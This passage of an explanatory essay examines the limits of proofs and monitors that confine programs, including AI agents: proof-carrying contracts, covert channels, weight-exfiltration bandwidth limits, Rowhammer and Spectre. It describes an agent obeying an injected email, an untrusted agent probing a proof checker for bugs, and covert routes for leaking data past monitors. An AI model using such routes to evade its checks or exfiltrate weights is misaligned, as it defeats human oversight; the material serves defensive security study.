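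This lets a host accept programs that contain SEND if they come with a proof that they never execute it. The host still can't accept every harmless program. For example, suppose a program searches for a contradiction in ZF and executes SEND only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the program never executes SEND, but this can't be proved from ZF's axioms.

The work of writing proofs was long the main obstacle to such schemes, but AI has greatly reduced it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Because these proofs depend on what one library does, they can establish much more about it than an exclusion argument could, but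 they don't apply to other programs.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the objection about models

Some researchers hoped to extend such guarantees to AI. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They suggested that AI systems should have to supply a proof that they meet human requirements, and that hardware should run only code that has such a proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a broader programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

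Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the physical world unless the model is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, no adequate model exists. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than any we have, and measurements of the people the molecule might reach.

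This objection is strong against guarantees about harm in general, but weaker against a claim such as "this program cannot write to the network card". A model for that claim has to include the processor, the memory and the connections to the card, but it can leave out human bodies, markets and politics. Unlike the human body, these parts were also built by engineers to follow a written description. The specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines long.

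Even so, a small model can be wrong. The seL4 project makes the same concession as Dickson, noting that its proofs don't hold if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. The narrow claim also rules out less. A program without a network card might still display instructions for making a dangerous molecule, and the seL4 theorems don't cover whether anyone follows them.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

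*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea to single actions by AI agents. For example, an agent that books a trip may spend at most 2,000 euros and send the customer's passport only to the consulate. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action will keep to these terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

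Each tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that using the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, either during the action or at the end. If C(s) means that state s complies with the contract, the agent has to prove two things:

- There is some s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.
- For every s′, if D(i, s, s′) holds, then so does C(s′).

The first condition excludes actions that the model doesn't cover. Such actions would trivially satisfy the second condition, because there would be no s′ to check. The agent may not know the exact state, so the proof has to hold for every permitted state that would look the same to it.

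In one scenario, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an address that isn't the consulate's, and the agent tries to obey. The Airlock can block this without detecting the trick, because the agent would have to prove a false statement, and a sound checker accepts no proof of one. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout for every agent and every sequence of requests, without assuming anything about how the agent works.

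Their theorem assumes that the agent is isolated, so that it can affect what the contract protects only by using the contract's tools. An agent that could write to the Airlock's memory might send the passport without supplying any proof. The isolation assumption is itself an exclusion claim. Somebody has to establish it separately, for example with a sandbox on a verified kernel, and the contract is only as reliable as that sandbox.

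Premise 2 also requires the tool models to include everything the tools can really do. Premise 4 is a problem when a term of the contract requires judgement. The parties appoint an AI model in advance to decide whether a hotel is good enough, and agree to treat its rating as the truth. The proof then guarantees only that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, so the family may still dislike it.

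The proof checker matters more here than it did for seL4, because the untrusted agent writes the proofs and might look for bugs in the checker. Ciliberto and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on flaws in its checker, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding such vulnerabilities. Lean now includes several independent checkers, one of which has been proved never to accept a contradiction, assuming that the set theory used in that proof is consistent. Before acting, an Airlock could require all of the checkers to accept a proof.

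### Guards that have to perceive the world

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. In their field, engineers may have to show that a critical system fails less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish this, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for systems that learn from data. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can stop it. Engineers can verify at least some of these simpler systems by conventional means.

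Many guards, however, need AI themselves. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise them, usually with software that has also learned from data. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding layers of simpler or differently built guards around such a guard until the outermost ones are conventional. A kernel that blocks a program's access to the network card can itself be conventional, because it only has to compare addresses and look up capabilities.

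## Does removing a program's devices also stop information from leaking?

Removing a device rules out the effects that need it, but a program can still leak a secret without using any device on the list. Someone may learn something about the secret from how long the program runs or how heavily it loads the computer. Even the seL4 proof about information flow doesn't rule out these leaks.

"This program never writes to the disk" and "this program never reveals the secret" are different kinds of claim. If a program writes to the disk, a record of that run shows the step where it happened. But a record of one run can't settle whether the program revealed a secret. Suppose one counter of the four-instruction counter machine holds a secret number, 7, and the program shows 7 on the screen. The program may have copied the secret, or it may show 7 whatever the secret is. To find out, we need to know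 what it would have shown if the secret had been 8.

### What a monitor can enforce

Many security mechanisms follow a program as it runs and stop it just before it breaks a rule. They include reference monitors, firewalls and most protection in operating systems. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument places three conditions on the rule:

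- It must judge each run by itself, because the monitor has no information about other possible runs.
- If it forbids the beginning of a run, it must forbid every continuation too. The program might stop at that point, before later steps could put things right.
- If it forbids a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to stop the program at some particular step.

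A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. One of Schneider's examples is "no Send after FileRead", which forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. To enforce this, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. The rule that a program must reveal nothing about the file fails the first condition, so no monitor of this kind can enforce it exactly.

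A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that bars a program from sending anything after it reads a file. This also stops programs that would have sent something harmless. The rule works only if "Send" covers every way of getting a message out, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

### Hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of rules that compare a system's runs. It treats a system as the set T of all traces its runs can produce. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so each trace can be checked on its own. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, and a system satisfies it if T ∈ H, so whether one trace is acceptable may depend on which other traces are possible.

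Taking operations away from a program can't make an excluded effect possible, which is why Sandlock's users can safely tighten its rules during a run. But removing some of a program's possible runs can make it leak a secret. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If an engineer removes the runs that output a fixed 0 or 1, the remaining system always outputs the secret.

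A stronger rule avoids this problem by requiring any two runs with the same public input to produce the same public output, whatever the secrets are. Removing runs can't break this rule, because every remaining pair of runs already satisfied it. We can also prove the rule with an invariant by imagining two copies of the system running side by side with the same public input and different secrets, because "the two public outputs have agreed so far" is a safety property of the pair.

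Some rules can only be proved by comparing more than two runs of a program. If a system splits a secret into k shares and outputs one share per run, an observer needs k runs to reconstruct the secret, so a proof that no observer can reconstruct it has to consider k runs together.

According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), an algorithm can decide a wide range of such rules for systems with finitely many states. Rules about every pair of runs are among the easiest to check. Rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that" take more computation, and each further switch between "every" and "there is" adds another exponential to the computation needed. Even the easier checks can be impractical for a whole computer, because it has so many states.

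### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory came long after the practical problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described the confinement problem in terms of a customer who gives private data to a service, which is a program that someone else owns. Lampson listed ways in which the service might pass the data to its owner:

- It keeps the data in its own memory until the owner calls it.
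- It writes the data to a file in the owner's directory.
- It creates a temporary file and lets the owner read it before the job ends.
- It sends a message to one of the owner's programs.
- It encodes the data in the bill, which the owner has to receive.
- It opens and closes files in a pattern that the owner can detect.
- It varies how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, and the owner measures how fast the computer responds.

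The trick with open files works on systems that don't let anyone write to a file while someone else is reading it. To send a 1, the service opens a file for reading. To send a 0, it leaves the file closed. The owner then tries to open the same file for writing, which fails if the service sent a 1. They use two more files to signal that a new bit is ready and that the owner has received it. The service never writes anything, so it needs only permission to read.

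A signal sent through the computer's speed is noisy, because other programs also affect the speed. But codes from information theory can still get a message through reliably if the sending program has any effect on the speed, although a weaker effect makes the message take longer to send.

Lampson divided these routes into three kinds. Storage channels use something the service can change and the owner can examine, such as a file or the fact that a file is open. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to pass information to the owner. Covert channels, such as the load on the system, are "not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers often use "covert channel" more broadly, to include signalling through open files.

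Lampson then proposed rules for confining a program, on the condition that it can't store anything between one call and the next:

- Total isolation: the program calls no other program. This would be enough, but it is impractical because it forbids system calls.
- Transitivity: if the program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too.
- Masking: the customer decides what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published formula, and the service could refuse the job if it disagreed.
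- Enforcement: the operating system makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

These rules depend on someone listing and blocking every channel through the operating system. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. This seriously weakens premise 3, which requires a list of every connection to the outside. A system call left off that list can at least be found in the kernel's code, but the code doesn't identify slowing the disk as a way to communicate.

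### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of secrecy that doesn't mention channels at all. It is called noninterference, and it requires that the actions of certain users make no difference to what another user observes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states it with three functions:

- run(s, α) is the state that the system reaches from state s after a sequence of actions α.
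- output(s, a) is the result that a user gets by performing action a in state s.
- purge(α, v) is the sequence α without the actions of users who must not influence user v.

If s₀ is the starting state, the system is secure when the following holds for every user v, every action a by v, and every sequence α:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

In words, v always gets the same result as if the other users had done nothing.

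We can test this definition on a four-line program for the counter machine: (1) DEC a, 2, 3; (2) INC b, 3; (3) SHOW c, 4; (4) HALT. All counters start at zero, except that a secret user may set counter a to 1 before the program starts. A public user watches the screen.

| Step | If a = 0 | Screen | If a = 1 | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | blank | (start) | blank |
| 1 | DEC a (finds zero, goes to line 3) | blank | DEC a | blank |
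| 2 | SHOW c | 0 | INC b | blank |
| 3 | HALT | 0 | SHOW c | 0 |
| 4 | (stopped) | 0 | HALT | 0 |

Suppose first that the public user has only one action, which runs the program to the end and returns the number on the screen. The result is 0 whether or not the secret user set the counter, so the two sides of the equation are equal and the program is secure.

Now suppose the public user's action is "step", which executes one instruction and returns what is on the screen. Let α be "set a to 1, step", and let the next action be another "step", which returns a blank screen. Purging α removes "set a to 1", and the final step then returns 0. These results differ, so the program isn't secure, and it leaks one bit. One step is very short on a real computer, but a programmer could lengthen the delay by replacing line 2 with a loop that takes a second.

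The program is the same and the network card stays idle in both tests. The verdict changes because the second model lets the public user observe time. A proof of noninterference therefore covers only the observations its model includes.

Goguen and Meseguer also found a way to prove noninterference one step at a time. Two states are alike for v if v can't tell them apart. In Rushby's version, it is enough to show that v gets the same results in alike states, that the same action takes alike states to alike states, and that an action by a user who must not influence v leads to a state like the one before. Induction on the length of the sequence then proves noninterference for all sequences of actions. This is close to the network card proof, except that most cases involve two states instead of one.

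Noninterference is too strict for many useful programs. A login program has to reveal whether a password was right, which is information about the password. Rushby describes a device that encrypts the body of each message but sends the header around the encryption, because the network needs it for delivery. The right policy for this device allows information to pass from the secret side to the public side only through the encryption or the header route. Rushby gives a form of noninterference for such policies, but it doesn't cover what each route may let through, so a program could hide secrets in the headers if nobody checks them.

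### Why time can't be removed like a device

Suppose we replace the counter machine's network card with a clock on the wall and ask whether the time at which something appears on the screen can depend on a secret. Every instruction takes time, so we can't stop programs from affecting this timing by choosing which instructions the machine has. If we removed SHOW, the public user could observe only when the machine stops, but that time can also depend on a secret.

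Monitors have the same difficulty. Schneider notes that a rule such as "nobody waits more than ten seconds for this resource" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time continues to pass. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. If a monitor stops a program because of something in the secret data, the stop itself leaks information about that data.

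Engineers therefore try to make timing independent of the secret or harder to measure. One method is to release every result at a fixed time. If a job usually takes a second but sometimes a minute, every customer then waits a minute. No algorithm can calculate the longest running time for every program, so the designer has to choose a deadline, and a job that misses it still reveals something. Programs that share a processor also need fixed turns. With ten programs, each gets a tenth of the time even when the other nine have nothing to do. The system must also clear the processor's caches between turns, because data left there by one program can change the speed of the next.

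Making a program's clock less precise is a less disruptive way to limit leaks. If a program can read the time only to the nearest tenth of a second, it will usually miss a difference of a millisecond. But a sender can make the signal longer or repeat it, which slows the leak without ending it. A program can also make its own clock by counting in a loop. In 2018, after researchers discovered attacks that used speculative execution (work a processor does before it knows whether the program needs it), browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages. They also disabled a memory-sharing feature that pages could use to build a better clock. These changes also impaired games and other programs that relied on precise timing or shared memory.

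Separate computers avoid the problem of shared load, at the cost of buying and running more machines. But a computer with no connection to any other still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves.

### Leaks from isolated computers

Researchers have measured how fast malicious software on an isolated computer can signal to a nearby receiver. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University did many of the experiments. Heat was the slowest medium, at one to eight bits per hour. Rates for sound ranged from less than one bit per second to tens of bits per second or more. Signals through the power supply reached about 1,000 bits per second, and light reached about 4,000. Radio rates varied the most. Many experiments achieved tens or hundreds of bits per second, but in 2020 another group reported 300,000.

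These rates come from demonstrations with a suitable receiver in range, and distance and shielding can reduce them. The attacker also has to get the software onto the computer. Even so, the results show that a computer can send messages without a network card. An inventory of the computer's transmitters would not have included these channels, because they use parts installed for other purposes.

### Limiting the rate

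For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information the covert channels can carry. If the channels together carry at most C bits per second, at most C × t bits can leak in t seconds. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key can leak in 4 minutes and 16 seconds. At that rate, a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 250,000 years.

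A monitor can also enforce a limit on total output. "No more than a million bits have left so far" is a safety property, and the monitor can count the bits without knowing which of them concern the secret. With n bits a program can send at most 2^n different messages, so the receiver can distinguish at most 2^n different secrets. The count has to include timing, because a program that can send a 0, a 1 or nothing each second has three choices, which can carry about 1.6 bits. The limit doesn't restrict channels that the monitor doesn't count.

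The 1985 edition of the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, sets thresholds for covert channels. Its *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats a rate above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings, since closing them could be very expensive and slow the system for everyone. It also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

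The table compares these thresholds with some of the measured rates and with an ordinary network connection:

| Rate | Example | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per hour | Heat, highest rate in the experiments above | 32 hours | 110 million years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Orange Book threshold for recording use | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | Orange Book limit for "acceptable" | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
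| 100 bits per second | Orange Book threshold for "high" | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 4,000 bits per second | Light | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |
| 300,000 bits per second | Radio, 2020 experiment | under a millisecond | 10 months |
| 1 billion bits per second | Ordinary network cable | under a microsecond | 2 hours |

The Orange Book's thresholds don't depend on the size of the secret. A channel slow enough to be acceptable under these thresholds could leak a key within minutes, while one a hundred times faster would be almost useless for stealing a terabyte.

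Anthropic has tried to use the size of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, to keep them from leaking. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had broken into much of the system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before security staff noticed.

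Anthropic's description doesn't give a figure for the limit, but it could be far higher than the Orange Book's and still be useful. At a million bits per second, which is 10,000 times the rate the Orange Book calls high, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to send. That may be long enough to detect a theft. A thief could shorten the time by compressing the weights, though this would make the model somewhat worse. The same limit wouldn't protect a password or a key, because these are so much smaller.

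The limit also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. If a data centre sends its customers a million tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token, it sends a terabyte in about three days. A limit loose enough for this traffic wouldn't prevent theft by itself, so the company would also have to recognise unusual traffic or set separate limits for different routes. Anthropic says its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. These measures don't restrict what the text might lead its readers to do.

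The current state of the limits isn't public. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed itself in version 3.0 of its safety policy to keep protections, including security controls, at least as strong as those of 2025 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in May 2026, Anthropic also promises protections at least as rigorous, but allows the specific tools to change. It leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers.

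In 2025 Anthropic described the bandwidth limits as a step towards keeping the weights on isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. By May 2026, after early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It planned to finish the first phase of its research on the question by 30 September.

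## When can hardware do things its instruction set does not describe?

Hardware can do more than its instruction set describes when an operation has an undescribed physical side effect that becomes strong enough to change a result. Premise 2 of the exclusion argument is that each operation has only the effects in its description. But every instruction moves electric charge, which slightly disturbs nearby components, draws on a shared power supply, and gives off heat and radio waves. Engineers leave these effects out of the description because they are normally too weak to change any result.

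### An evolved chip that used disconnected cells

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that no person designed. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified the configuration. The circuit had to give a high voltage for one of two tones, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a low voltage for the other. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock or other timing component, and each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones varied.

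Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly tests a set of candidates and makes new ones by combining and randomly changing the best. It started with 50 random configurations. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit told the tones apart without visible errors. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

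To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output. About half of the cells and wires lay on such a path. Thompson then held cells at constant values and found that 32 of them mattered. Some of these had no path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were held constant. One of them was essential, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced the others through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

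On this chip, a cell could affect the output even though no path connected them. The wiring diagram was accurate, but it did not include every way one cell could affect another, so the lack of a path did not rule out an effect.

The circuit worked perfectly only over the range of about 10 °C to which the experiment had exposed it, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. The genetic algorithm was not bound by the restrictions that human designers place on how the parts of a circuit can interact. Those restrictions let designers understand each part separately and avoid such dependence on temperature and location.

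### An oscillator that turned into a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) reported a similar search that produced a sensor nobody had installed. The search used a board with ten transistors and programmable switches to connect them. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the scoring also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise.

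Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits didn't oscillate steadily but amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These signals were stable enough during the two milliseconds of each test for the circuits to score well. Other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, and some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains.

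Premise 3 requires a list of every connection to the outside. It would have failed too, because a list of the board's devices would have included transistors and switches but no radio receiver. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced such a sensor, because the programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach the simulated circuit. A proof about a hardware model is also limited to the outside influences that the model includes.

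In both experiments, however, the search could rewire the hardware, and it kept whatever worked physically. A program on an ordinary processor cannot rewire anything, and the processor's designers leave margins so that small disturbances do not change its results. The experiments therefore do not show whether software alone can use an effect that the instruction set does not describe.

### Rowhammer

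Software can make many ordinary computers do things their instruction sets do not describe. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. Reading a cell opens its whole row, and each opening makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program opens a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can change, an effect known as Rowhammer.

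In a simplified model, each opening removes 1/278,000 of the charge in a neighbouring cell, and the cell's value changes from 1 to 0 when half the charge is gone:

| Times the row has been opened | Charge left in the neighbouring cell | Value of that cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 50,000 | 82% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 64% | 1 |
| 138,999 | just over 50% | 1 |
| 139,000 | 50% | 0 |

In a description of the machine that includes only bits, the first 138,999 reads change nothing, and the next read changes a bit even though it is the same operation. An induction over the instruction set fails here because its description of the machine's state leaves out the charge.

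In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and caused errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 openings of a row were enough, and a program has time for more than a million between refreshes. Up to one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. Kim and colleagues note that these errors break the rules that a read should not change any data and that a write should change data only at its own address. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, call these errors perhaps the first circuit-level failure to become a widespread security problem.

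### How a harmless instruction undid Native Client's guarantee

Native Client, Google's browser sandbox, relied on nobody being able to write to a module's code after the validator had checked it. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed that a module could change its own checked code without writing to it.

Seaborn and Dullien's program used CLFLUSH, an instruction that removes data from the processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. According to its description, CLFLUSH affects only where the processor keeps its copies, so Native Client's validator allowed it. But without a copy in the cache, the processor must read from main memory each time, so a program can open the same rows of memory often enough to flip bits nearby. Some flips turned a jump that Native Client had restricted into one that could go anywhere. About 13% of the possible flips in the code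 for that jump were useful to the program.

The proof that a module could execute only checked instructions was still correct for the code the validator had examined, but after a flip the processor was running different code. The failure of premise 2 therefore also broke premise 5, which says that the program cannot change the list of operations.

Seaborn and Dullien also attacked Linux itself. A flip in a page table, the list of memory that a program may use, gave an ordinary program access to all of the computer's physical memory. They found flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, but warned that a laptop that showed none might still be vulnerable, because testing cannot prove that a laptop is safe.

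### Newer memory and graphics cards

Manufacturers have since added circuits meant to detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows. These defences seemed to work well in DDR5, the current generation of memory for personal computers. According to *TFL* (2026), the first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules. Later analyses attributed this to the defences, since the cells were no harder to disturb than before.

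Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, worked out how the Rowhammer defences operated and then caused bit flips on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested. They gained full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek, so the result does not show what share of DDR5 modules in general are vulnerable. The modules' built-in error correction did not stop the attack, the researchers told The Hacker News (*RowHammer Attack*, 2025).

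Graphics cards, which run most AI models, have their own memory. In 2025 researchers changed one bit in an Nvidia card's memory and reduced an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the 2026 GeForge attack caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 card and 202 on an RTX 6000. On the RTX 3060, its developers used the flips to take control of the whole computer.

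An IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can access, does not always prevent an attacker from using bit flips on a graphics card to gain root access to the computer. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) describes an attack that works with the IOMMU switched on. The attack flips bits in the card's memory, then exploits flaws in the card's driver, which runs on the computer's main processor.

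Devices can also cause bit flips in the computer's main memory. *Thunderhammer* (2025) demonstrates this through the connectors for expansion cards and Thunderbolt devices, and describes earlier work that used traffic arriving at a network card. A proof that considers only what the processor's instructions do to memory would not cover these cases.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 several groups of researchers disclosed two processor weaknesses, called Meltdown and Spectre. Both let a program read data without changing any.

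To save time, a modern processor may guess the outcome of a check, such as whether an address is within a program's memory, and execute the next instructions before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, it discards their results. The instruction set describes only the final state, which is the same as if those instructions had never run.

But the discarded instructions may have brought data into the cache, and the processor does not undo this. A later read of the same data is faster, so a program that times the read can reveal what the discarded instructions did, contrary to the assumption that they leave no trace.

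Meltdown affected mainly Intel processors and let a program read memory that belonged to the operating system. In Spectre, the attacker makes the processor guess wrongly, so that another program, or trusted code in the same program, briefly reads something it should not. Spectre affected nearly all fast processors. It also weakened WebAssembly, the instruction set for running sandboxed code in browsers, because a processor could read past the end of a module's memory before it finished checking the address.

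The older method, address masking, works better in this case. A mask calculates a permitted address instead of checking a proposed one, so the processor has no outcome to predict. Browser makers added these masks in 2018, but the masks did not cover every form of Spectre. In 2019, Google's browser developers concluded that they could not reliably keep secrets from untrusted code in the same process, and they relied instead on running different websites in separate processes.

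Cloud computers are exposed because customers share processors. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich described VMScape, an attack that used a form of Spectre to read data from the software that manages a customer's virtual machine. It read 32 bytes per second on one generation of AMD processors. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, so an attacker who knew where it was stored could read it in a second.

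These attacks weaken an exclusion argument about actions less than Rowhammer does. Reading the kernel's memory does not let a program write to the network card. If the kernel accepts only positions in the program's own list of capabilities, the tokens that grant access to objects, then reading a capability's bits does not let the program use it either. A stolen password is different, because anyone who knows it can use it.

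### How a program becomes a different machine

A changed bit does not have to give an attacker control immediately. Dullien's 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* explains what can happen next. Programmers intend a machine with certain states and moves between them, and they write a program that imitates it on a real computer. The computer has many more possible states. Some represent the intended states, and others occur briefly on the way from one to the next. Dullien calls the rest weird.

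If a bug or a hardware fault puts the computer into a weird state, one the program was not designed to handle, the program keeps running. It applies steps meant for intended states, and the results can be quite different. Each input from an attacker then acts as an instruction to a new machine whose instruction set nobody wrote down. Dullien calls this a weird machine, a term security researchers already used less formally. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

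Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Anyone who sends the right password receives the secret, and the server then deletes both. The attacker may stop the server once, at any moment, and flip any one bit of its stored data.

One version of the server keeps the passwords and secrets in a linked list, where each record also stores the location of the next. Flipping a bit in one of these stored locations can make the server start reading in the middle of a record and treat a secret as a password. Dullien gives a sequence of ordinary requests that then obtains another user's secret.

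The other version keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches it from the top. A flip in this table can only alter a password or a secret, or make two passwords the same. Dullien proves that an attacker who cannot flip bits could obtain the same outputs with at most 10,000 extra requests. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, so 10,000 extra guesses have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of success.

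This proof covers a single bit flip in the stored data, but not flips in the program or in a few of the registers. It would not have helped Native Client, where the flip was in the program. The proof still shows that a designer can sometimes limit the damage from a fault without preventing the fault.

A weird machine is still built from the computer's own instructions. In Dullien's example computer, those instructions can do arithmetic, copy data, jump, read input and print, but they cannot operate a network card, so neither version of the server could send a packet, even after a bit flip. The induction over an instruction set covers every state of the machine, including the weird ones, so bugs in an untrusted program do not affect its conclusion.

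Bugs and faults can put trusted software, such as a kernel, into a weird state, meaning one its designers did not intend. The kernel may then carry out different operations in response to the same system calls. The proofs for the seL4 kernel rule out bugs in the verified code that would cause this, but they don't rule out a hardware fault that flips a bit.

### Removing the instruction

Google responded to the attack on Native Client by forbidding CLFLUSH, but that instruction was only the easiest way to make reads reach the memory chips. The official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2015-0565* (2020), describes the flaw as Native Client having allowed CLFLUSH. Seaborn and Dullien listed several other methods that might work, including prefetches, which are hints to the processor to fetch data early, and ordinary reads in the right pattern. Within months, other researchers had caused bit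 flips with JavaScript, which has no CLFLUSH instruction. Ten years later, *ρHammer* (2025) used prefetches to make the attack work again on recent Intel processors.

Removing an instruction restores premise 2 only if no other instruction has the same physical effect. Rowhammer's effect comes from reading memory, which almost every useful program needs to do. Seaborn and Dullien also found that operating systems could not stop ordinary programs from using CLFLUSH on Intel and AMD processors.

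The alternative is to repair the memory so that reads match their description again. Error correction helps only partly. The usual codes can correct one wrong bit in a group of 64 and detect two, but Kim and colleagues found 2,266 groups with three or four wrong bits in one module. Refreshing the memory more often leaves less time for flips. SecurityWeek reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by 8.4%. In 2014, however, the worst module needed refreshes almost eight times as often as normal.

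Kim and colleagues proposed refreshing a row's neighbours with a small probability each time the row is opened. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance that a neighbour gets no refresh during 139,000 openings is 0.999^139,000, or about 4 × 10^−61. But by 2020 researchers had found chips where about 9,600 openings, divided between the rows on either side, were enough to flip a bit. The chance of no refresh during 9,600 openings is 0.999^9,600, or about 1 in 15,000, and a program can make hundreds of attempts per second. The defence still works if designers raise the probability, but they have to know how sensitive the chips are.

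Marazzi and colleagues think future memory will need a more systematic defence, such as a counter for each row. The memory would refresh a row's neighbours whenever its count reached a limit. This could restore the premise in the case of Rowhammer, if the limit is low enough and the refresh covers every row the disturbance can reach.

### Physical separation

Designers can leave empty rows between the memory of different programs, but this relies on the disturbance reaching only immediately neighbouring rows. In 2014, Kim and colleagues thought this was likely but could not rule out longer distances. In 2021, Google researchers demonstrated bit flips two rows away.

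Separate computers provide much stronger protection. An untrusted program with its own processor and memory cannot use Rowhammer to corrupt another computer's data through shared memory chips, or Spectre to read that data through a shared cache. But any cable between the computers still needs to be checked, and data can still leak through heat, sound and radio waves.

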